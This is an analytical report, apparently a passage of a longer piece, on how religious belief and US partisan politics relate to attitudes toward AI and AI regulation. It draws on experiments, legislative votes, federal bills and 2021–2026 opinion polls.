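Experiments offer better evidence about cause. Duke Fuqua School of Business' *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI* describes experiments in which Duke researcher Keisha Cutright and a colleague randomly chose half of the participants to think about God. In one, those participants wrote about what God meant to them. In another, patients in a dental clinic's waiting room heard either music that evoked God or secular music. The experiments involved recommendations about choices such as financial products, dental treatments and romantic partners.

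People who had been thinking about God were more willing to rely on AI recommendations. Cutright got the idea from noticing that many people see both religion and AI as diminishing the role of humans.

The reminders probably caused the difference, but music that evokes God may be slower or calmer than other music, and a relaxed patient may be more willing to accept any suggestion. Some well-known psychological effects of subtle religious cues have also disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments.

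The experiments also don't show what religious people think of AI in general, because an atheist can write a paragraph about God and a devout person may already think about God all day without a reminder.

Religion could make people more open to AI's advice without making them more willing to grant it legal standing. A believer may see both human advisers and machines as limited compared with God, and so think that she loses little by consulting a machine. But she may also believe that humans are special because they are made in God's image, and so refuse to give a machine a person's rights. This explanation is speculative, because Zheng and colleagues did not ask their participants about rights for AI.

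### Do believers follow their leaders?

In *Antiqua et Nova*, its 2025 note on AI, the Vatican holds that humans are moral agents and machines are not, so people must remain responsible for decisions made with AI. Zheng and colleagues report that the Vatican has also warned against putting human-made objects in God's place, and that Pope Leo XIV has warned against treating AI as an oracle.

The public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a statement of principles with evangelical leaders in 2019. They rejected giving any technology human worth, dignity or moral agency, and denied that people can hand moral responsibility in war to a machine.

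Leaders of other faiths have also called for human responsibility. In 2024, representatives of Buddhism, Islam, Judaism, Shinto and other religions met in Hiroshima to sign the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which requires that someone always take responsibility for what a machine does. Because the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life started the Rome Call, the document is better evidence of what these leaders could agree on than of what each tradition teaches about machines.

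Believers' answers only partly match these positions. Religious members of the public show greater support for regulation and bans, which fits their leaders' calls for human control, and religious researchers are reluctant to treat AI like people, which fits the denial of AI personhood. But the frequent use of chatbots for moral advice fits poorly with the pope's warning about oracles.

Believers sometimes object when a machine seems to take a religious office. When the website Catholic.com introduced an AI "priest", a public backlash led it to remove the clerical title within two days. However, the people who complained may have been a small and unusually committed group. They objected to a machine being presented as a priest, so they could still have been content to ask it questions.

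The surveys can't show whether religious leaders influence anyone's opinion of AI. Zheng and colleagues group all Christians together, so their results don't distinguish Catholics, who might listen to the pope, from Baptists, who probably wouldn't. Across their two studies, only 29 of the 695 participants were Buddhist, Hindu, Jewish or Muslim. Even where believers and leaders agree, both may be drawing on the same scripture, or on worries about AI that most other Americans share.

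### Religious countries and religious people

Comparisons between countries give a different impression from the surveys in Chile and the United States. Flanders and Nungsari used World Values Survey data to sort 24 national samples into three groups by people's values. The religious and traditional group rated AI most favourably on average, even though its people were not especially optimistic about science.

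As with individualist countries, a national average doesn't show what the most committed individuals think. Flanders and Nungsari also found that secular thinking was linked to a more favourable view of AI among moderate, secular people, but possibly to a less favourable one among people who trusted institutions and took part in civic groups.

Religious countries tend to be poorer, and people in many emerging economies trust AI more than people in rich ones do. That trust may come from hopes of economic growth or national strength, which religious and secular people can share.

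## Do politicians and campaigners divide along party lines over AI?

Members of Congress divide by party over AI more sharply than voters do. Most Democrats want more safeguards, while most Republicans want few new rules. But the main safety bills in the House have sponsors from both parties, and the long fight over state AI laws has split Republicans. Campaign groups and company executives are harder to sort by party.

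### Local and state officials

Hatz and colleagues surveyed people in American local government in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). Most politicians had not yet taken a position on AI.

Democratic and Republican officials expected much the same effects from AI. Overall, 83 per cent thought it would increase surveillance and 69 per cent misinformation, and the parties did not differ significantly on either. Republicans were slightly less hopeful about its effects on physical health and quality of life.

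They differed much more over what governments should do. Officials rated policies from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Hatz and colleagues coded Democrats as 0, independents as 1 and Republicans as 2, so the gap between Democrats and Republicans is twice the coefficient for party. For government regulation of AI in general, it is:

2 × −0.363 = −0.73

The table repeats this calculation for some of the 15 specific policies. The model estimates any change in the gap separately, so these figures are for 2022.

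| Policy | How much more Democrats supported it (points) |
|---|---|
| Universal basic income | 1.72 |
| Higher corporate income taxes | 1.32 |
| Stronger social safety net | 1.11 |
| Rules for AI in parole and sentencing | 0.79 |
| Bias audits for AI used in hiring | 0.77 |
| Government regulation of AI in general | 0.73 |
| Rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair | 0.61 |
| Retraining for workers who lose jobs to AI | 0.56 |
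| Stricter data privacy rules | No significant difference |
| Ban on police use of facial recognition | No significant difference |

The parties differ most on taxes and welfare, which they argued about long before AI. These officials disagreed about the role of government but mostly agreed about the dangers of AI, where cultural theory would also lead us to expect disagreement.

By 2023, support for regulation had risen from 43 to 68 per cent among Republican officials and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democratic officials, according to Hatz and colleagues' preprint. The gap halved from 32 points to 16, but the change was not statistically significant in the published model, so it may be partly chance. Many officials also hadn't had to deal with the issue. More than half felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 57 per cent thought their local government was unlikely to face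 any such decisions in the next few years.

A comparison of parties can miss disagreements between politicians and the people they represent. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians tended to think technology complements workers and favoured long-term policies, while constituents were more likely to think it replaces workers and wanted protection against short-term harm. Differences in the make-up of the two groups didn't explain the gap. Politicians were more sceptical of the economic benefits in places with a lot of earlier automation, which suggests that local experience affects their views.

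American state legislators seemed to agree that AI needs managing but disagree about how. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. Almost all supported careful management of AI, and 65 per cent preferred to start regulating immediately rather than wait. But 67 per cent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Most Republicans wanted oversight that was less formal, and 8 per cent wanted industry to regulate itself.

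Only about 2 per cent of the legislators contacted took part in the survey, and only about 43 of the participants were Democrats. In a sample this small, even a 15-point party difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance, so the survey is weak evidence that the parties agreed on any particular issue. The gap over formal regulation is more believable because it is wide.

### When a state bill becomes partisan

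Jacobson and colleagues also studied how four AI laws passed, and these cases show what can divide the parties. In 2019, Idaho considered a bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Its Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, first wanted to require proof that the software was free from bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, so supporters dropped the requirement and argued for transparency instead. The revised bill, which opened the software's data to the public, passed unanimously.

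Illinois went in the opposite direction. Both parties supported its 2019 law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, and to get their consent. In 2021, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity.

In Colorado, a 2021 bill about discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. A year later, a bill that paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools won some Republican votes, even though a pause is stricter than the testing and reporting that the insurance bill required. Jacobson and colleagues point out that six academics supported the facial recognition bill, while none had testified on the insurance bill. But ten insurance associations had testified against the insurance bill or asked for major changes, and only two witnesses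 opposed the facial recognition bill. The bills differed in too many ways to tell why some Republicans voted for the second.

In these cases, bills about secrecy or privacy won support from both parties, while bills about racial discrimination tended to divide them. This fits surveys of the public, in which conservatives worry less than liberals about discrimination by AI. But the researchers chose only from bills that became law, which leaves out bills that failed because the parties couldn't agree. AI may therefore have divided the parties more in these years than the four cases suggest.

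### Congress in 2026

Newer evidence shows a much wider divide in Congress. For NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, published in mid-2026, the journalist Anusha Mathur used public statements and bills to classify 256 members as generally positive toward AI, generally critical or mixed. Nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans were positive and less than 15 per cent were critical. Among the Democrats, nearly 60 per cent were critical and less than 15 per cent were positive.

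Mathur calls her method subjective, and it mixes opinions of AI with opinions about regulating it. Members who sponsored safeguards usually counted as critical of AI, and those who argued for deregulation usually counted as positive. A member who loves the technology but wants safeguards could therefore be counted as a critic. The database covers slightly less than half of Congress, and the other members may have less partisan views, since people who feel strongly are more likely to make statements.

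Mathur emailed every member to check how she had classified them. A dozen Democrats moved out of the critical category, mostly after anxious messages from their staff. Only one Republican office asked for a change, and it wanted its member listed as more positive. Republicans seem comfortable being seen as the party that favours AI, while many Democrats don't want their party to be seen as against it.

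Several members told Mathur that the parties had worked together more closely a few years earlier. In 2024, a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations. These are some evidence of polarization since then, but a task force can agree on recommendations that its members would never pass as laws. Nobody sorted Congress the same way in 2023, so we can't measure how far the parties have moved apart.

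### Votes on blocking state laws

The most important votes concern whether the federal government should stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing most state and local AI rules to a large budget bill. Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025) reports that the ban passed the Energy and Commerce Committee by 29 votes to 24, with Democrats united against it. Frank Pallone, the committee's leading Democrat, called the ban an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech". His amendment to remove it failed by 24 votes to 29, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025).

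The full House then passed the budget bill by 215 votes to 214, with one member voting present (MeriTalk, *AI Regulation Debate Heats Up as House OKs State Preemption Bill*). That vote is weak evidence of members' views on AI, because the bill also contained most of President Trump's plans for taxes and spending.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban (*Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Senate Commerce Committee). Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, had proposed the amendment. The count overstates how much senators agreed, because even Ted Cruz, the Republican who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once he had lost.

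Cruz had tried to save the ban with a compromise. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that senators had already cut it to five years and limited it to states that wanted a share of $500 million in federal funding. After the deal fell apart, Cruz blamed China, California's Democratic governor and left-wing groups that he said wanted states to "mandate woke AI". PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* notes that he left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who also opposed it.

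Those Republicans had reasons that a conservative could readily accept. Blackburn feared that the ban would let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*. Arkansas's Republican governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, celebrated the result as a way to "take on big tech". Defending state laws also appeals to people who distrust the federal government, whatever they think of AI. Republican voters are divided over the same question.

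In state legislatures, majorities of both parties have continued to support AI bills. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Illinois had passed a bill requiring developers of large AI models to plan against catastrophes and have an independent auditor check that they follow their own policies. The vote was nearly unanimous, so most Republican legislators supported the bill despite a threat from Trump over state AI laws. Democrats still drive much of this lawmaking. Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* finds that Democratic leadership, combined with other conditions such as a younger electorate, is associated with more AI legislation.

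### Federal proposals in December 2026

By early December 2026, the main proposals for federal safety rules were still bills, drafts or outlines. The FRONTIER Act was the furthest along of the bipartisan proposals. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, and shows that the bill went to House committees in July. It would require large AI developers to have safety frameworks and independent assessments, and would override state safeguards.

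The override has lost the bill support among safety campaigners. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomes the independent assessments but criticises the override and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. In a statement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, defends uniform standards as better than fifty sets of state rules, an argument that many people associate with Republicans.

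Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The bill includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and it would leave states free to adopt stronger laws. The sponsors describe the bill differently in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs stresses that "No industry gets to police itself," while Maloy wants clear rules and room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

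Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators' own September draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws. All three proposals would give Washington new powers over AI companies, and they differ most clearly on what happens to state laws. Each party is divided over who should write the safety rules, which is a separate question from whether to have federal rules at all.

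Narrower AI bills divide the parties less. The House Science Committee approved several on research, education and reporting flaws in AI systems, and it accepted many amendments by voice vote (House Science Committee Democrats, *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*). A voice vote usually means that nobody expected a close result, but it leaves no count of who was opposed. Data centres are more contentious. In September, Senate Democrats blocked a Republican-led bill meant to protect households from data centres' energy costs because they thought it was too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*.

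Republican leaders seemed in little hurry to pass an AI law. At the end of September, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will control them from January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to start again in the new Congress, and Trump could still veto it.

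### Bills against AI personhood

Republican-controlled legislatures in Idaho and Utah have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. Idaho's 2022 law also applies to animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that also covers land, plants and bodies of water. In Ohio, Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican, introduced House Bill 469 in 2025. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from marrying or owning property, and hold the humans and companies behind them responsible for any harm.

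Most liberals would probably oppose AI personhood, so Republican sponsorship of bills against it doesn't prove that the issue is partisan. A Democrat who cares little about human uniqueness might support the Ohio bill to stop companies from blaming their software when someone gets hurt.

Votes on the Idaho and Utah laws are also a poor test of opinion about AI. Environmental campaigners have tried to win legal rights for rivers and lakes, and a legislator could vote for or against these laws because of their views on those rights. Votes on a bill about AI alone would be better evidence.

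### What each camp appeals to

Politicians who oppose new rules mostly appeal to free enterprise. "The less government is involved in this, the better," Representative Tom McClintock, a California Republican, told NOTUS. A libertarian could say the same, but other Republicans who oppose new rules care more about national power. Andy Barr of Kentucky called AI an economic and security issue and "a China issue". Free enterprise and national power can lead to different policies, since a nationalist may want strict limits on selling AI chips abroad and a libertarian may not. None of the Republicans Mathur talked to opposed all regulation, so consistent libertarians seem to be rare in Congress.

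National conservatives and religious critics want to protect families, work and faith from sudden change. An essay in Compact, a political magazine, defines conservatism as "the preference for the devil you know over the devil you don't". By that definition, conservatives should be wary of AI. At the 2025 National Conservatism conference, one speaker called for a worldwide end to the development of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He warned that it would ruin work, marriage and religion even if humanity survived it.

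The Institute for Family Studies supports less drastic policies based on the same values. Institute for Family Studies (2026) accuses technology lobbyists of seeking an override of state AI laws so broad that earlier versions would probably have ended state regulation of social media too. It prefers a bill from Blackburn that would let states adopt stronger protections for children and consumers.

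Critics on the left talk about ownership and corporate power. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who usually votes with Democrats, says AI isn't inherently bad and asks "WHO controls it & for what purpose?" He has proposed a pause on AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The Compact essay calls it odd that America's best-known socialist is almost alone in making such a conservative proposal. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, complains of "extreme concentration of wealth at the top" and the cost of data centres. Neither man's criticism depends on the idea that AI might escape human control.

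AI safety groups have campaigned alongside both progressive and conservative organisations. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter to Senate leaders about "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The signatories included safety groups, Public Citizen, Consumer Reports, the progressive group Demand Progress Action and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, and for states to keep the right to go further.

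That coalition is evidence that people with opposed values can want the same rule. A group worried about monopolies and a group worried about marriage can agree that companies shouldn't write their own safety standards. They would find it much harder to agree on whether an AI system should avoid offending minorities or whether a chatbot should discuss abortion with a teenager. The letter only briefly mentions the safety of children using chatbots and leaves out discrimination, which probably made it easier to sign.

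### Divisions inside the parties

The same two questions, how strict to be and whether to override the states, also divide Democrats. Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill, released in June 2026, would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A leading House Democrat soon undercut it. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that some Democrats wanted to compromise while others wanted sweeping regulation.

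Industry money may keep some Democrats from taking a harder line on AI. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS that AI companies were putting "a tremendous amount of money" into the 2026 elections. Some Democrats also share the Republican fear of falling behind China. Unions, which fear job losses, and environmental groups, which object to data centres, are on the other side.

Cruz and Blackburn represent two Republican positions that have little to do with how conservative someone is. Conservative Missouri senator Josh Hawley, for example, is one of the technology industry's harshest critics. Trump has mostly opposed strict rules, although around June 2026 he issued an executive order that added some oversight of AI companies. According to *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026), Democrats generally favoured heavier regulation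 in September, but members of both parties were "all over the map".

This is compatible with Mathur's wide partisan gap, because a party can have a clear average position and still be unable to act on it. For example, if 70 per cent of Republicans are positive about AI and 15 per cent are critical, the critics can still stop a bill that needs every Republican vote.

### How Fox News frames the danger

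News organisations can turn a worry shared by both parties into a partisan one. Hansen (2026), in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, analysed Fox News's coverage of AI risks since ChatGPT appeared. The network presented the risks mainly as a threat from China, as ideological overreach by "the Left", or as something for individuals to manage. Hansen calls this pattern a "red-techno scare", a new form of anti-communism, and argues that it leads people to see fewer government responses as legitimate.

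Each of these descriptions of the danger suggests a different remedy. Someone who fears China may want faster development or tighter export controls. Someone who fears "woke AI" may want rules about political bias, or may oppose state laws against discrimination, as Cruz did. Someone who thinks people are responsible for protecting themselves may see less for a regulator to do. None of these views is an obvious reason to require safety tests, although fear of China could justify tests for national security.

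Hansen's findings show how one network talks, but without a similar analysis of left-leaning outlets, we can't tell how unusual it is. Jacobson and colleagues cite earlier research that compared left- and right-leaning outlets' coverage of facial recognition. It found that left-leaning outlets emphasized the risks more, while right-leaning ones promoted the security benefits and warned about its use by authoritarian governments abroad. Both sides reported dangers but tended to blame different people for them.

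Hansen also has a goal of her own, to promote AI that improves society, and her term "red-techno scare" is an interpretation rather than a measurement. Someone who thinks China is the main danger would call the same coverage accurate. Her claim that the three frames recur is easier to accept than her claim that they amount to anti-communism.

### Is it safety or "regulatory capture"?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development, though he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed a law for the largest developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

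David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry controls its regulator, usually so that the rules protect established companies from new competitors. Large companies can afford audits and lawyers more easily than start-ups can, so strict rules might help Anthropic even if they cost it money.

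Party explains some of this dispute, since Sacks speaks for a Republican administration that prefers light regulation. But it doesn't explain who supported Amodei. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, one of the biggest donors to Trump's 2024 campaign, all backed his September call. Republicans such as Maloy and Obernolte also support outside checks on AI companies, although their bills differ from Amodei's plan.

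All four executives run large AI companies that might benefit from fewer rivals, so company interest could explain their support. A sincere belief that AI is dangerous could explain it equally well. The details of the plan are slight evidence of sincerity, because a power to block training would first affect the companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic, and might never affect a start-up that builds modest systems. Still, a company could propose strict rules while expecting Congress to pass mild ones.

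People on the left who distrust corporate power have the same reason as Sacks to worry when an industry helps write its own rules. One answer is to exempt small companies, as the FRONTIER Act would by applying only to developers that spend heavily on AI research. Its sponsors say this would spare smaller firms unnecessary paperwork, and it makes the bill harder to describe as a barrier to newcomers. But the bill's override of state laws would be most useful to large companies, which operate in every state.

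Whether a proposal amounts to capture therefore depends on its details, and a person's party is a poor guide to them.

### Who should hold power over superintelligent AI?

The argument in late November was about delegating decisions to AI rather than regulating it. On 25 November, Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

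Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI system that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

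The people in this dispute did not divide along party lines. They were mostly executives, and all of them publicly favoured human control. They disagreed about whether people at a rival company really believed something else. Meta and OpenAI compete with Anthropic for customers and staff, so Wang and Altman had a commercial reason to stress the contrast, though they may also have been sincere.

Amodei's distinction matters more than the accusation. A person can let software drive her to work and still insist that voters decide the speed limit. Many of the surveys on conservatives' attitudes to AI concern tasks such as driving or diagnosis, so they are little evidence of who would accept AI in government. Wanting to regulate AI companies doesn't show whether someone would accept it either. Amodei had asked for strict government control over AI development only weeks before critics accused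 his company of being too willing to give AI control. The same person could hold both positions, since they might want a slow and careful path to a future in which AI makes many of the decisions.

Politicians would probably not split along the usual party lines over giving AI governing power. Religious conservatives who reserve moral responsibility for humans and left-wing critics who fear rule by technology companies would both have reason to object. A free-market Republican who wants the government to leave AI companies alone might also object, because a government run by AI is still a government. The executives' dispute does not indicate how those politicians would choose between a human official they distrust and an AI system that suits their politics.

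## Is public opinion on AI becoming partisan?

Since 2023, Democrats have grown more worried about AI and Republicans less so. At first this brought the parties closer together, because Republicans had been more worried. But support for regulating AI held steady or rose slightly in both parties in 2026. The widest gaps appear when pollsters ask about the politicians in charge of AI policy.

### Questions that pollsters have repeated

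Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since.

Although the average has held steady, the two parties have moved in opposite directions. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the share of Democrats who were more concerned rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023 and 51 per cent in June 2025. Among Republicans, the share fell nine points between 2023 and June 2025, to 50 per cent.

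The Republican figure for 2021 follows roughly from the 37 per cent of all adults who were more concerned that year. Pew counts independents with the party they lean toward, which leaves few people outside both. If the parties were the same size, then:

(31 + Republican share) ÷ 2 = 37, so the Republican share was about 43 per cent

Concern rose by about 15 points in both parties between 2021 and 2023, so the gap between them hardly changed. Over the next two years, concern fell by nine points among Republicans and rose by five among Democrats, shifting the gap by 14 points. Even if each of the four percentages used to calculate the 14-point shift had a margin of error of three points, the shift's margin of error would be only about six points.

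In 2023, Republicans were 13 points more concerned about AI than Democrats. By 2025, Democrats were one point more concerned, because the two parties had moved in opposite directions. If both kept moving at the same rate, Democrats would be 15 points more concerned by 2027, though the trend may not continue.

Age may explain part of the rise in concern among Democrats. Among people aged 30 and over, concern rose mainly before 2023, while among younger adults it has kept rising, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Young Americans lean Democratic, so some of the increase among Democrats may come from young people's fear for their jobs and have little to do with party.

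Pew has also repeated two questions about confidence. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and compared their responses with answers from 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania ran two surveys closer together, in early 2026 and that summer. Of the 1,320 people in the summer survey, 1,241 had also answered the earlier one.

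In the table, a positive gap means that more Democrats than Republicans gave the answer.

| Answer | Pollster and date | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew, 2021 | 31 | About 43 | About −12 |
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew, 2023 | 46 | 59 | −13 |
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew, June 2025 | 51 | 50 | +1 |
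| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | Pew, 2024 | 54 | 70 | −16 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | Pew, February 2026 | 74 | 61 | +13 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly | Pew, 2024 | 59 | 60 | −1 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly | Pew, February 2026 | 65 | 53 | +12 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 77 | 53 | +24 |
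| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 80 | 58 | +22 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 57 | 39 | +18 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 69 | 54 | +15 |
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 45 | 38 | +7 |
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 41 | 36 | +5 |

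The partisan gap in confidence in the government was slightly smaller in 2026 than in 2024, but it had changed direction. Comparing only the sizes of the two gaps would miss this 29-point swing.

Another Pew survey suggests that the swing came early. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The wording differs from the question in the table, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The new administration had had little time to act on AI, so many people were probably just judging the new president.

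In the same survey, Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI more than they trusted their own country. Fifty-four per cent of them trusted the EU, compared with a third of Republicans.

The question about companies is the clearest case of polarization in the table. Republicans and Democrats gave almost the same answers in 2024 but were 12 points apart by 2026. By then, Trump had returned to the presidency and embraced the AI industry.

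None of the three partisan gaps that Annenberg measured in 2026 widened. However, the measurements spanned only four months, and each gap has a margin of error of about seven points, so a small change could have gone undetected. The clearest change was in opposition to data centres, which rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

Comparing polls from different firms can suggest a trend that doesn't exist. In July 2026, YouGov found that 68 per cent of Democrats and 56 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 12 points. In September, AP-NORC found a 22-point gap on a similar question. The parties may have moved apart over the summer, but much of the increase could be because the firms recruit respondents differently and offered different answer options.

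### Republicans warm to AI companies

In May, Axios (2026) published the Harris Poll's annual survey on the reputations of the best-known companies in the United States. In it, 44 per cent of Republicans and 35 per cent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Democrats were also more likely to expect AI to harm their own careers and wages: 40 per cent did, compared with 32 per cent of Republicans.

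People are poor judges of how their own opinions have changed. A Republican who has heard Trump praise AI, for example, may misremember what she thought of it before. The company scores are better evidence because Harris collected them in both 2024 and 2026. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The partisan gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened.

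The partisan gap in views of Anthropic was only one point, despite the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The gap was 64 points when Change Research set the company against Pete Hegseth, so most people probably had no partisan view of Anthropic until a pollster mentioned a member of Trump's cabinet.

Opinions of AI in general now differ by party as well. Balara reports that in a 2026 Fox News poll, 53 per cent of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 61 per cent of Democrats viewed it unfavourably. At most 39 per cent of Democrats can therefore have viewed it favourably, which makes the gap at least 14 points. Three years earlier, Republicans had been the more worried party in Pew's surveys.

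### Opinions of AI and opinions of Trump

The September 2026 poll *Trump and AI* asked the same 1,007 likely voters about their own priorities and about the president. Seventy-three per cent of Republicans and 80 per cent of Democrats prioritised safety over innovation, a gap of seven points. The gap was 36 points on Trump's handling of AI policy, which 40 per cent of Republicans and 4 per cent of Democrats approved of, and 73 points on his performance as president.

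Far fewer Republicans approved of Trump's AI policy than the 77 per cent who approved of Trump himself. Only 18 per cent disapproved of the policy, while the largest group, 42 per cent, weren't sure. Among Democrats, only 10 per cent weren't sure, perhaps because people who already dislike a president don't need to know much about a policy to disapprove of it.

The poll also asked what voters thought Trump prioritised. Forty-two per cent of Republicans said innovation, 28 per cent said safety and the rest weren't sure. Since 73 per cent of Republicans put safety first themselves, at least 15 per cent of them must have wanted safety first while believing that Trump did not:

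73 + 42 − 100 = 15

The true share could be as high as 42 per cent. These voters could adopt Trump's priority, decide he is wrong, or keep supporting him for other reasons and ignore the conflict. A single poll can't show which they will do.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a similar contrast. In its survey, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans thought Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, would have done a better job than him on AI regulation. That 65-point gap was the smallest across the eight policy areas surveyed. The gap was 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

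AI was also the issue on which the most people thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump. In each party, 22 per cent gave that answer on AI regulation, compared with 6 or 7 per cent on immigration. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, finds the relative lack of partisan disagreement striking and thinks the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do".

A 65-point gap is still very large. The same people were only 24 points apart on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, so asking about Harris and Trump instead made the gap nearly three times as wide. Much of the partisanship in AI polls is therefore ordinary partisanship about leaders, which would appear whatever policy the pollster named.

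Republicans don't always follow Trump, even when his position is plain. He has pushed for AI to expand as fast as possible, but Republicans opposed a data centre in their own community by 52 to 18 per cent in a September 2026 survey (UMass Poll, *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction*, 2026). Even his strongest supporters opposed one, by 42 to 25 per cent. Overall, 57 per cent of Americans thought Trump had handled AI poorly, up seven points from March.

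Data centres are a hard test of Republicans' loyalty to Trump, because people who live near one bear some of the burden. Republicans might follow him more readily on a question that doesn't affect them personally, such as whether a company in California should have to test its models.

### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Two polls seemed to contradict each other in September 2026. The New York Times and Siena found that 42 per cent of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40 per cent trusted Democrats more. AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports announced that Democrats had "a significant advantage" on AI.

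Neither pollster's usual leaning explains the conflict between the two polls. Rasmussen's results have often favoured Republicans, but its poll found the Democratic advantage. Having too many Republicans in the Times/Siena sample can't fully explain that poll's result either, because Democrats led in it by at least seven points on the economy, immigration, the cost of living and the deficit.

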